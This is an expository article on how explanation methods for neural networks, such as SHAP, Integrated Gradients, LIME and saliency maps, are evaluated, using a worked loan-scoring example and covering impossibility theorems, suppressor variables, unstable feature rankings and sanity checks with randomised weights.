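# Testing explanation methods for neural networks, and why no standard procedure exists

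## What explanation methods do and what it takes to test one

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, which it learns from examples during training. Even when a trained network predicts very well, the people who built it may be unable to say why a particular input led to a particular output, because the answer is spread across millions or billions of weights. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained model, and usually one input, and reports what produced the output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists what people hope to do with such reports: find faults in a model or its data, discover new associations in science, and identify what to change to get a different outcome. Researchers test explanation methods in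 several ways, but each has known faults, and the field has not agreed on a standard procedure.

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied after training to a model that wasn't designed to provide explanations. They usually produce attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each input feature or internal part of the model mattered to its output.

### The main kinds of method

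Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by subtracting debt from income, both in thousands of dollars, and counts income only up to 50. The bank lends to applicants who score 25 or more. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 30 scores 50 − 30 = 20, so the bank refuses the loan. Real networks do not come with a rule this short, but a network could learn this one, and because we know the rule, we can work out by hand what each explanation method returns.

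The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For this applicant, another thousand dollars of debt lowers the output by one point, so debt gets −1. Income is already past the ceiling, so another thousand dollars of it changes nothing and income gets 0.

Integrated Gradients measures change from a reference input that stands for "nothing special". Let the reference be an applicant with an income of 20 thousand dollars and a debt of 10 thousand, who scores 10. For each input, the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the real applicant and multiplies it by the change in that input. The real applicant's income is 40 thousand dollars higher and affects the score for three quarters of the way, which gives 0.75 × 40 = +30. Debt is 20 thousand higher and lowers the score by 1 per thousand, which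 gives −20. The two add up to 10, the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property completeness.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the reference values, swaps in the applicant's real features in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in score from swapping it in. Here it again gives +30 for income and −20 for debt, because the two do not interact in this bank's rule. When features do interact, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give different results.

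LIME generates artificial applicants close to the real one, runs the model on them, fits a simple model (typically a linear one) to the scores, and returns the simple model's coefficients. These depend on how far the artificial applicants can differ from the real one. Income gets a coefficient of 0 if the artificial incomes are between 55 and 65, but about 0.16 if they are spread evenly from 40 to 80 and all weighted equally. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, lists this dependence among LIME's limitations.

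| Method | Income | Debt | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | points per thousand dollars |
| Integrated Gradients | +30 | −20 | points |
| SHAP, same single reference | +30 | −20 | points |
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | 0 | −1 | points per thousand dollars |
| LIME, wide neighbourhood | +0.16 | −1 | points per thousand dollars |

Other tools read a network's activations, the numbers that its internal units take on while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. For the loan model, it might output "has defaulted before", along with how reliably it can recover that fact from a given layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many. For the refused applicant, it would output a short list of active features, one of which a researcher may have labelled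 "heavy debt". In circuit discovery, researchers switch internal parts off or swap their activations for those from another input, then draw a diagram of the parts on which the refusal depends. These tools examine the computation more directly than input scores do, but the explanations they produce can still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe detects information the network encodes, which the network may not use.

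Some networks take graphs as input. A row of numbers describes a loan applicant reasonably well, but it describes a molecule or a web of payments poorly because much depends on what connects to what. A graph represents such data as nodes (atoms, bank accounts) and edges (chemical bonds, payments between accounts). A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for every node and updates the lists in rounds, a process called message passing. In each round, it combines the lists of a node's neighbours, often by adding or averaging, and uses the result and the node's old list to compute a new one. After two rounds, a node's list depends on everything within two steps of it. The network uses the final lists to make its prediction, whether about one account or a whole molecule. Explanation methods for these networks, called explainers, score nodes, edges or node features, or return a small piece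 of the graph. If the bank scored applicants by the accounts they deal with, an explainer might return the three payments that lowered an applicant's score.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

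Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. Any loan officer would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful to the model. Doubling the applicant's income would leave the score at 20, while paying off five thousand dollars of debt would secure the loan. Now suppose another bank's network has learned from old records that application forms with many blank fields tend to go with bad loans, and it rejects an applicant for that reason alone. An attribution that puts all the weight on the blank fields would be faithful, but it would seem so implausible that the loan officer would probably think the explanation software was broken.

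The officer has no good way to tell. A strange explanation can come from a bad explanation method or a bad model, and a sensible-looking one doesn't prove that either is sound. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, covers the four combinations of sound or flawed model and faithful or unfaithful heatmap (a picture that colours the important parts of the input). Someone who judges by how the heatmap looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of the four.

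The more dangerous mismatch is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is much smaller than the model, so it leaves something out, and a critic who searches long enough will always find an input on which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

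### No answer key

Testing an ordinary predictive model is simple in principle, because researchers can hold back examples with known outcomes and count how often the model predicts them correctly. Explanations of a trained network have no known outcomes to check against. Dembinsky and colleagues note that establishing the correct explanation would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to supply. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, runs into the same problem with language models, where it remains unclear whether current scores measure faithfulness or something narrower. Human judges can't solve this problem either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations would not need them.

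Secrecy is part of the problem for outsiders, but a developer can read every weight and rerun the network on any input. Even so, there is no agreed way to turn all that arithmetic into a short answer. The bank's rule is fully known, yet "how much did income matter?" has two defensible answers. Income didn't matter if the question is what a slightly larger salary would change, but it mattered by 30 points if the applicant is compared with a low-paid reference.

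Haufe and colleagues see this vagueness as the underlying problem. Researchers who invent popular methods often define an algorithm without first stating what problem it solves. The paper that introduced LIME never defines which features would be correct to highlight, so the only definition of importance is whatever LIME outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, are less concerned. They argue that every attribution method rests on choices (what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare with, which neighbourhood counts as local), that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, and that researchers should report these choices along with the scores. Reporting them is good practice, but Haufe and colleagues have the stronger argument when someone means to act on the result. For example, a refused applicant who learns that the bank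 used a reference income of 20 still does not know whether to ask for a raise.

Because the correct explanation of a network is usually unknown, researchers have tested explanation methods indirectly: with mathematical proofs, comparisons with untrained networks, removal of the parts that a method marked as important, artificial models whose correct explanation is fixed in advance, and trials with users.

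### Why testing has to come before use

Bilodeau and colleagues' main cautionary example is a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, which had real decisions at stake. Liu and colleagues wanted to know which eligibility criteria (the rules about who may enrol) cancer trials could drop. Their tool, Trial Pathfinder, re-creates finished lung-cancer trials from databases with tens of thousands of patients. It computes the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death under two treatments, for different combinations of criteria. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a criterion's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding it, over all combinations of the others. Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival".

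A criterion can have a Shapley value of zero even though dropping it would change the hazard ratio. For example, a trial might have two criteria, an age limit and a blood-test limit. Adding the age limit alone raises the hazard ratio by 0.1, but adding it when the blood-test limit is already in force lowers the ratio by 0.1. The Shapley value of the age limit is the average of these two changes, which is zero, yet dropping the age limit from the full trial would raise the ratio by 0.1.

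Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that such conclusions from SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores can be no better than guesses. Their theorem covers features that vary continuously, whereas a trial criterion is either applied or not, but the two-criterion case doesn't depend on the theorem. The lung-cancer criteria may still not have mattered. Recomputing the result without the disputed criterion could settle that question, which the near-zero scores could not.

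The same reading was still in use in 2026. In *Data-driven trial design*, a Pfizer study of trials of the drug dupilumab, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) take Shapley values close to zero to suggest that an eligibility criterion has no significant effect. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease they kept 9 of 29 criteria, which raised the number of eligible patients in their records from 4,333 to 118,739. They also recomputed the treatment effect with the smaller set, which is the check that matters, although it tests the twenty dropped criteria together rather than individually. Their summary puts the change in the estimated effect at under 10%, but in their results table the ratio of flare-up rates goes from 0.51 with all the criteria to 0.35 with nine. The 0.51 has a wide margin of error.

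Many users who distrust one method run another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with these methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according to another.

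Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. It was worse on German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features, than on a set of criminal defendants with seven. On news text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, showed almost no correlation (0.001) in how they ranked single pixels. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either relied on an arbitrary habit, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

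Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) attributes it to the methods' different goals, which is consistent with the values of 0 and +30 for the bank's applicant. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign of robustness. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give income +30, and an applicant who took that as advice to earn more would be refused again.

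An explanation can also change when the prediction barely changes. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that kept the network's output nearly constant but turned the heatmap into one they had chosen beforehand. This worked on all six methods they tried. In the reverse failure, some heatmaps still look sensible after an experimenter randomises the network's weights.

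Ordinary data preparation can have a similar effect without an attacker. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on 120 cases in which grouping a numerical feature such as age into bands changed between 0.8% and 5.8% of the predictions, but materially changed the SHAP scores in a large majority of the cases. A bank that changed how it records age could therefore make nearly all the same decisions but give most applicants different reasons for them.

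### Three levels of evaluation

The most common way to sort the tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Their application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with its real users doing their real task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. The experimenter compares their performance with a reasonable baseline. For the bank, loan officers would work through actual applications. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might look at an explanation and guess what the model decided. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed measure instead of people, such as how far the score moves after someone deletes the features marked as important.

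Tests become less expensive from the real task to the computed measure, but also less connected to what users care about. Even success on the real task doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would make better decisions, so the system would pass a test with real users on a real task, even though its highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Trials with people measure usefulness, so faithfulness needs separate tests. Those are mostly computed measures, and each is a stand-in for a correct explanation that nobody has. Doshi-Velez and Kim left the choice of good stand-ins to further research.

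## Proofs about what attribution scores can show

A mathematical proof can test an explanation method without a substitute for the correct explanation. A researcher picks a question about the model that has a definite answer, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, and works out whether anyone could answer it from the attributions alone. Bilodeau and colleagues used this approach to prove that conclusions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores can be no better than guesses. Other researchers have proved that attributions can highlight features that carry no information about the outcome, and that no ranking of correlated features can have all the properties users expect of it.

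### The guessing theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Take a model f, an input x with p features, and scores Φ₁ to Φₚ for those features. A complete method's scores add up to the gap from the reference, as the loan applicant's +30 and −20 did. With several reference inputs, the gap runs from the model's average output over them:

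Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here X is a reference input and E stands for the average. Integrated Gradients usually uses a single reference input, while SHAP usually averages over training data.

Linearity concerns models whose features do not interact, so that the output is a sum of separate one-feature functions:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

For such a model, a linear method gives feature j the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

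A model with only one feature is enough to show the problem with these properties. Let the reference input be 0 and the input to explain be 1. One model is the straight line f(t) = t. Another rises with a slope of 1.5 until t = 0.8, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at t = 1. Both models' outputs go from 0 to 1, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both, and a user who sees only the score cannot tell which model it came from. Yet a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

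Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question about a model as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that raising a feature raises the output, and the alternative that it lowers the output. The user decides whether to reject the null hypothesis based on the score, possibly with some randomness. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is measured on the model for which the user's decision rule performs worst.

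A user who ignores the model and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Guessing always produces two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the sum can never be higher than it is for guessing. The two curves show why. Because they have the same score, any rule rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, p, for both. The user is then right about the bent curve with probability p and right about the straight one with probability 1 − p.

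The proof builds such a pair for any local behaviour the user might ask about. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because one can keep the function fixed near the input and change it further away until the gap from the reference matches the score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The constructed model can ignore all but one feature, and that feature's score must then match the one-feature case.

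This requires two assumptions. At least some of the reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, so that there is room for the bend. The class of possible models must also include the bent functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption, since many of them compute functions made of straight pieces. Linear models don't meet it because they cannot bend, so a linear model's slope follows from its score.

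The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete and does not depend on a distant reference. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. However, it can miss the effects of larger changes. The gradient for the loan applicant's income was 0, and it would still be 0 if the ceiling on income were lifted for anyone earning over 70.

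Bilodeau and colleagues accept the objection that every short summary of a large model leaves something out, so some different models will always share a summary. They add that these models can differ in exactly the respect the user wants to know about. They also prove an average-case result for curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 for between a quarter and a half of the curves. For example, if n is 2 and the reference inputs are spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, the slope is positive when a exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only when a exceeds 4, so the signs disagree for about 31% of the curves.

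### Experiments on trained networks

Neither proof establishes how often real networks behave this way, because networks are not trained to defeat the user. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit applications, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. These measurements showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output reacted unusually strongly to the feature. The researchers then checked how well a user could have answered these two questions from the attributions.

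SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because networks trained on simple tabular data are nearly linear near any one input. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing. The choice of reference input also affected how well Integrated Gradients did, and a user could not have known in advance which choice was better.

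These questions are about small changes, which favours methods based only on small changes. The image result is also about single pixels, while people reading a heatmap usually care about regions. The experiments are still a fair test of the common habit of reading a positive score as a reason to increase the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, running the model many times on altered inputs. A loan officer who wonders whether a higher income would help the refused applicant can enter one and rerun the model. For harder questions, they guarantee that enough random queries will find an effect of a given size if the output cannot change faster than some known rate, because such an effect cannot fit in an arbitrarily narrow gap between queries. The guessing theorem still applies to models that meet this condition, so the improvement comes from querying the model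 about the exact question.

Brute force takes a lot of computation. In the paper's example, an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels could move a model's output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so brute force suits questions about only a few features.

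### Suppressor variables

The guessing theorem is about what a model does. Many users also hope to learn about the world from a model, for instance which measurements are associated with a disease. Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for this, the statistical association property. A method has the property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model learns to predict.

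Their simplest counterexample fits on one line. Let Y be the target, let X₂ be noise unrelated to Y, and let an instrument record

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model adds the two features and is never wrong, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. Suppose two patients both have Y = 1, with noise of 0.4 for the first and −2 for the second. The first patient's features are then X₁ = 0.6 and X₂ = 0.4, and the second's are X₁ = 3 and X₂ = −2. With a reference input of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives X₂ a score of 0.4 for the first patient and −2 for the second. The model outputs 1 for both, and the scores differ only because of the noise.

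X₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that still improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is linked to high blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and an attribution may then highlight age. A doctor could wrongly conclude from this that older people are more at risk.

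Suppression is usually less perfect than in the one-line case. In their Example A, the target is −1 or 1 with equal probability, X₁ is the target plus noise, and X₂ is noise alone. The best linear model gives the features these weights:

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises (the square roots of their variances), c is the correlation between them, and α only sets the overall scale. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂. X₂ contains no information about the target, yet its weight is slightly larger in magnitude. This weight is justified because X₂ lets the model remove 64% of the noise variance in X₁, which raises its accuracy from about 87% with X₁ alone to about 97% with both features.

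*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what popular methods return for this example. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so it credits X₂. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients also credit X₂, as does deleting a feature and measuring how much the model's error rises. With the numbers above, the paper's formulas give a rise in squared error of 0.25 for removing X₂ and 1.02 for removing X₁. A researcher who checked an explanation by deleting features would therefore conclude that X₂ belongs in it.

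Switching to a model that people can read does not solve the problem either. Anyone can inspect the full model X₁ + X₂, but its two equal weights still suggest that both features contain information about the target. Haufe and colleagues conclude that people can misread even a simple model if they do not know how its features relate to each other.

A method called Pattern avoids the mistake by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. In Example A, this covariance is zero for X₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a simple model around one input, as LIME does, then uses nearby training data to measure how each feature varies with the simple model's output. Researchers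 have since tested older and newer methods on simulated data with planted suppressors.

Gjølbye and colleagues' toy example also exposes a gap in the association property. The label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two features each contain one of the signals plus some noise, and a third feature contains only the noise. PatternLocal gives the third feature a score close to zero, as intended. Neither of the other two features is associated with the label on its own, since knowing one signal leaves both labels equally likely. Haufe and colleagues define their property for single features, so a strict reading would rule out crediting either feature, even though they contain the signals that determine the label. The property is a useful warning about suppressors, but a full definition of importance would have to cover combinations of features.

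### Explaining the model or the data

A defender of SHAP can reply that the model does use X₂. If someone changes X₂ and leaves X₁ alone, the output changes by the same amount, so an explanation of the model that left out X₂ would be false. Haufe and colleagues instead imagine a change in the source of the noise. X₁ would then move by the opposite amount as X₂ changed, and the output would stay the same. The two sides disagree about whether to imagine editing one number in the input or changing the thing that the number measures.

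Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, separate the two aims. Model-centred attribution measures how much a feature matters to a particular model. Data-centred attribution measures how informative the feature is in the data, regardless of how any model uses it. They note that a model may ignore some informative features, and they explain its use of uninformative ones as overfitting, or learning accidents of the training data. Suppressors show that a model can also have a good reason to use an uninformative feature.

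The same division appears in a long argument about SHAP. To compute a Shapley value, SHAP must calculate the model's average output when only some of the features are known, so it needs values for the rest. The interventional version draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, while the observational version draws only values that tend to occur together with the known ones.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version with a small example. A model returns its first feature, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ignores its second feature, which always equals the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The interventional version gives all 0.5 to the first feature. The observational version gives 0.25 to each, because knowing the second feature reveals the first. Janzing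 and colleagues regard a non-zero score for an ignored feature as a clear error, because a program's inputs are the causes of its output and the ignored feature has no effect on that output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the application. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub and let imaginary applicants reset their highest-ranked features to average values. Applicants who followed the interventional ranking lowered their predicted risk far more than those who followed the observational one, because the observational ranking led them to change some features the model barely used. The observational version did better when the aim was to discover which features were truly related to an outcome. A sparse model tends to keep one of several correlated features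 and drop the others. The observational version spread credit among them, so it recovered more of the true features.

Observational scores can also help an auditor look for proxies. A lender might leave race out of a model but include postcodes that reveal it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives redlining, the refusal of services to certain neighbourhoods, as a case where crediting indirect influence is desirable. The paper also notes that both kinds of score have drawbacks. Observational scores require modelling how the features relate to each other, while interventional scores require running the model on combinations of features that may never occur.

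Chen and colleagues' "true to the data" explanation, observational SHAP, still fails Haufe and colleagues' requirement because it can give credit to suppressors. In the one-line example, X₂ alone gives no information about Y, but it determines Y once X₁ is known. Observational SHAP averages X₂'s contribution over both orders of adding the features, so X₂ gets some credit.

The model-centred view is right for a refused applicant, a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, or an engineer looking for a fault, and a suppressor should appear in the explanations they receive. A scientist looking for signs of a disease needs the data-centred view. A doctor choosing a treatment needs more than either view, because a feature can be associated with an illness without causing it. For example, treating a symptom may change a model's prediction without improving the patient's illness.

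Audits of models are harder to classify. A hiring model that gives weight to sex may be exploiting a difference between men and women, or correcting for a difference in some other feature that has nothing to do with the job. A model-centred score is non-zero in both cases. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a similar situation with images in which a watermark is equally common in both classes. A model may use the watermark only to subtract it from the pixels underneath, and the models in that study did equally well on images without one. An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted and changed the model to ignore it might make the model worse for no benefit. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define a separate standard of correctness for each such purpose.

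### Rankings of correlated features

The choice between model and data also affects whether an explanation should change when a developer retrains the model. Training involves random choices, and two features that are collinear, or strongly correlated, can often substitute for each other. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next a model that relies on savings. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that under these conditions no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

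They define the three terms as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- A ranking is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model.
- A ranking is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP scores.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one trained model scores income above savings, and another scores savings above income. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say income above savings. If the ranking is stable, it must keep that order for the second model. But to be faithful to the second model, it must put savings above income. Choosing the opposite order leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

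The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. Correlation between features makes such pairs of models likely, but the contradiction itself doesn't depend on it. If two features are fully interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model produces another model with the same error and the two features' scores reversed. This may not happen when features are correlated but not equally useful.

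Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The impossibility result needs no assumption beyond the Rashomon property, while their wider set of 305 theorems and lemmas uses 16 axioms. While writing the proofs for Lean, they found two inconsistencies in the original axioms that informal review had missed. The check guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but only experiments can show whether a given bank's models satisfy it.

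Their remedy is to train many models, average the attributions and accept ties between interchangeable features. This suits someone who wants to know what the data support. It is less suitable for the refused applicant, who needs an explanation of what one particular model did. Such an explanation ought to change when the model changes.

To find out how often rankings change in practice, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 tree-based models on each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had the opposite order from the majority in more than 10% of the models. The survey counted any correlated pair, however minor, although the paper's introduction describes these as datasets where the "most important feature" changes. The problem was much rarer in datasets with fewer than 20 features, affecting 12 of 34.

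Neural networks did worse in a smaller comparison on breast-cancer data. Across 20 networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of features passed the 10% threshold. SHAP approximates its scores by random sampling, which could have caused some of this, so the researchers also recomputed the scores 20 times for one fixed network. Only 47 pairs then passed the threshold, so the main cause was differences between the networks.

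In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of refused applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used. In data on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, none of the three pairs of correlated features had an unstable ranking. Applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so retraining did not change which ranked higher.

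## Tests against untrained networks and random baselines

Erasing everything a model has learned should change the explanations of it far more than retraining should. Researchers can check this without knowing the correct explanation. They replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, run the explanation method again on the same input, and compare the two explanations. If they look the same, the original explanation cannot be about what the network learned, because the random network has learned nothing.

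Suppose the bank used an explanation method that always highlighted the largest number on the application form. For the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 30, it would highlight income, and a loan officer would probably find that sensible. It would also highlight income if the bank replaced the model's weights with random ones. Nobody would discover this by looking only at explanations of the real model.

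### Randomising weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests for image networks. A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to the output. The researchers noticed that some popular saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture. An edge detector uses no trained model, so a saliency map can look convincing without containing any information about the network.

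Their first test randomised the weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they gave the output layer random weights and recomputed the heatmap, then randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. In the single-layer version, they randomised one layer and left the others as trained, which shows how much the heatmap depends on that layer. They used Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing.

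In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a seven might carry the label "two", and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the heatmaps are the same, they cannot be explaining how the images relate to their true labels.

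They compared heatmaps using rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it both with and without the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output. They also used two measures of visual similarity, one based on local structure and one on the directions of edges.

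| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the output changes with the pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at certain units on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
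| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Picture stayed, signs changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient multiplied by the change from the reference input | Picture stayed, signs changed |

The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Shuffling the training labels changed the guided backpropagation maps somewhat, but they still highlighted most of the digit.

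The mixed result for the last two methods comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, background pixels have the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the network's weights. The digit's pixels have the value 1, so the product there equals the gradient, which can be positive or negative. Two networks with unrelated weights therefore produce the same digit shape with unrelated signs inside it. In the photograph tests, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a small bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, so someone who looked only at the picture would have missed the change.

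Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, checked this by leaving out the multiplication. Without it, Integrated Gradients maps of the Inception network turned into noise by the third layer of randomisation, and their structural similarity to the original was about half what it was with the multiplication. On a network that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, Integrated Gradients passed the test with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores over that list to get one score per word, which mostly cancelled out the effects of the multiplication. They recommend computing explanations with and without the multiplication to see how much of the result comes from the input alone.

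### The verdict depends on the task

A method can also fail these tests without being flawed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network's output may depend on it. Highlighting the digit could then be correct for both the trained and untrained networks, and the similarity of the two maps would not show whether the method works. Many of the standard photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

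Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the right heatmap of a trained network should differ from that of a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged images from the whole ones.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit.
- They put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

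Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. For the photograph pair, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures. Plain gradients gave the same result, so the test no longer gave a reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods.

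Their evidence is a set of example heatmaps judged by eye, though they knew in advance which object mattered. It is enough to refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. The narrower result from 2018 still stands. On ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmap for a working network and a damaged one, so an engineer could not have used it to detect the damage.

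The outcome also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They inspected the maps and scored how strongly each method responded to randomised weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. The methods differed only on Faster R-CNN, where both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

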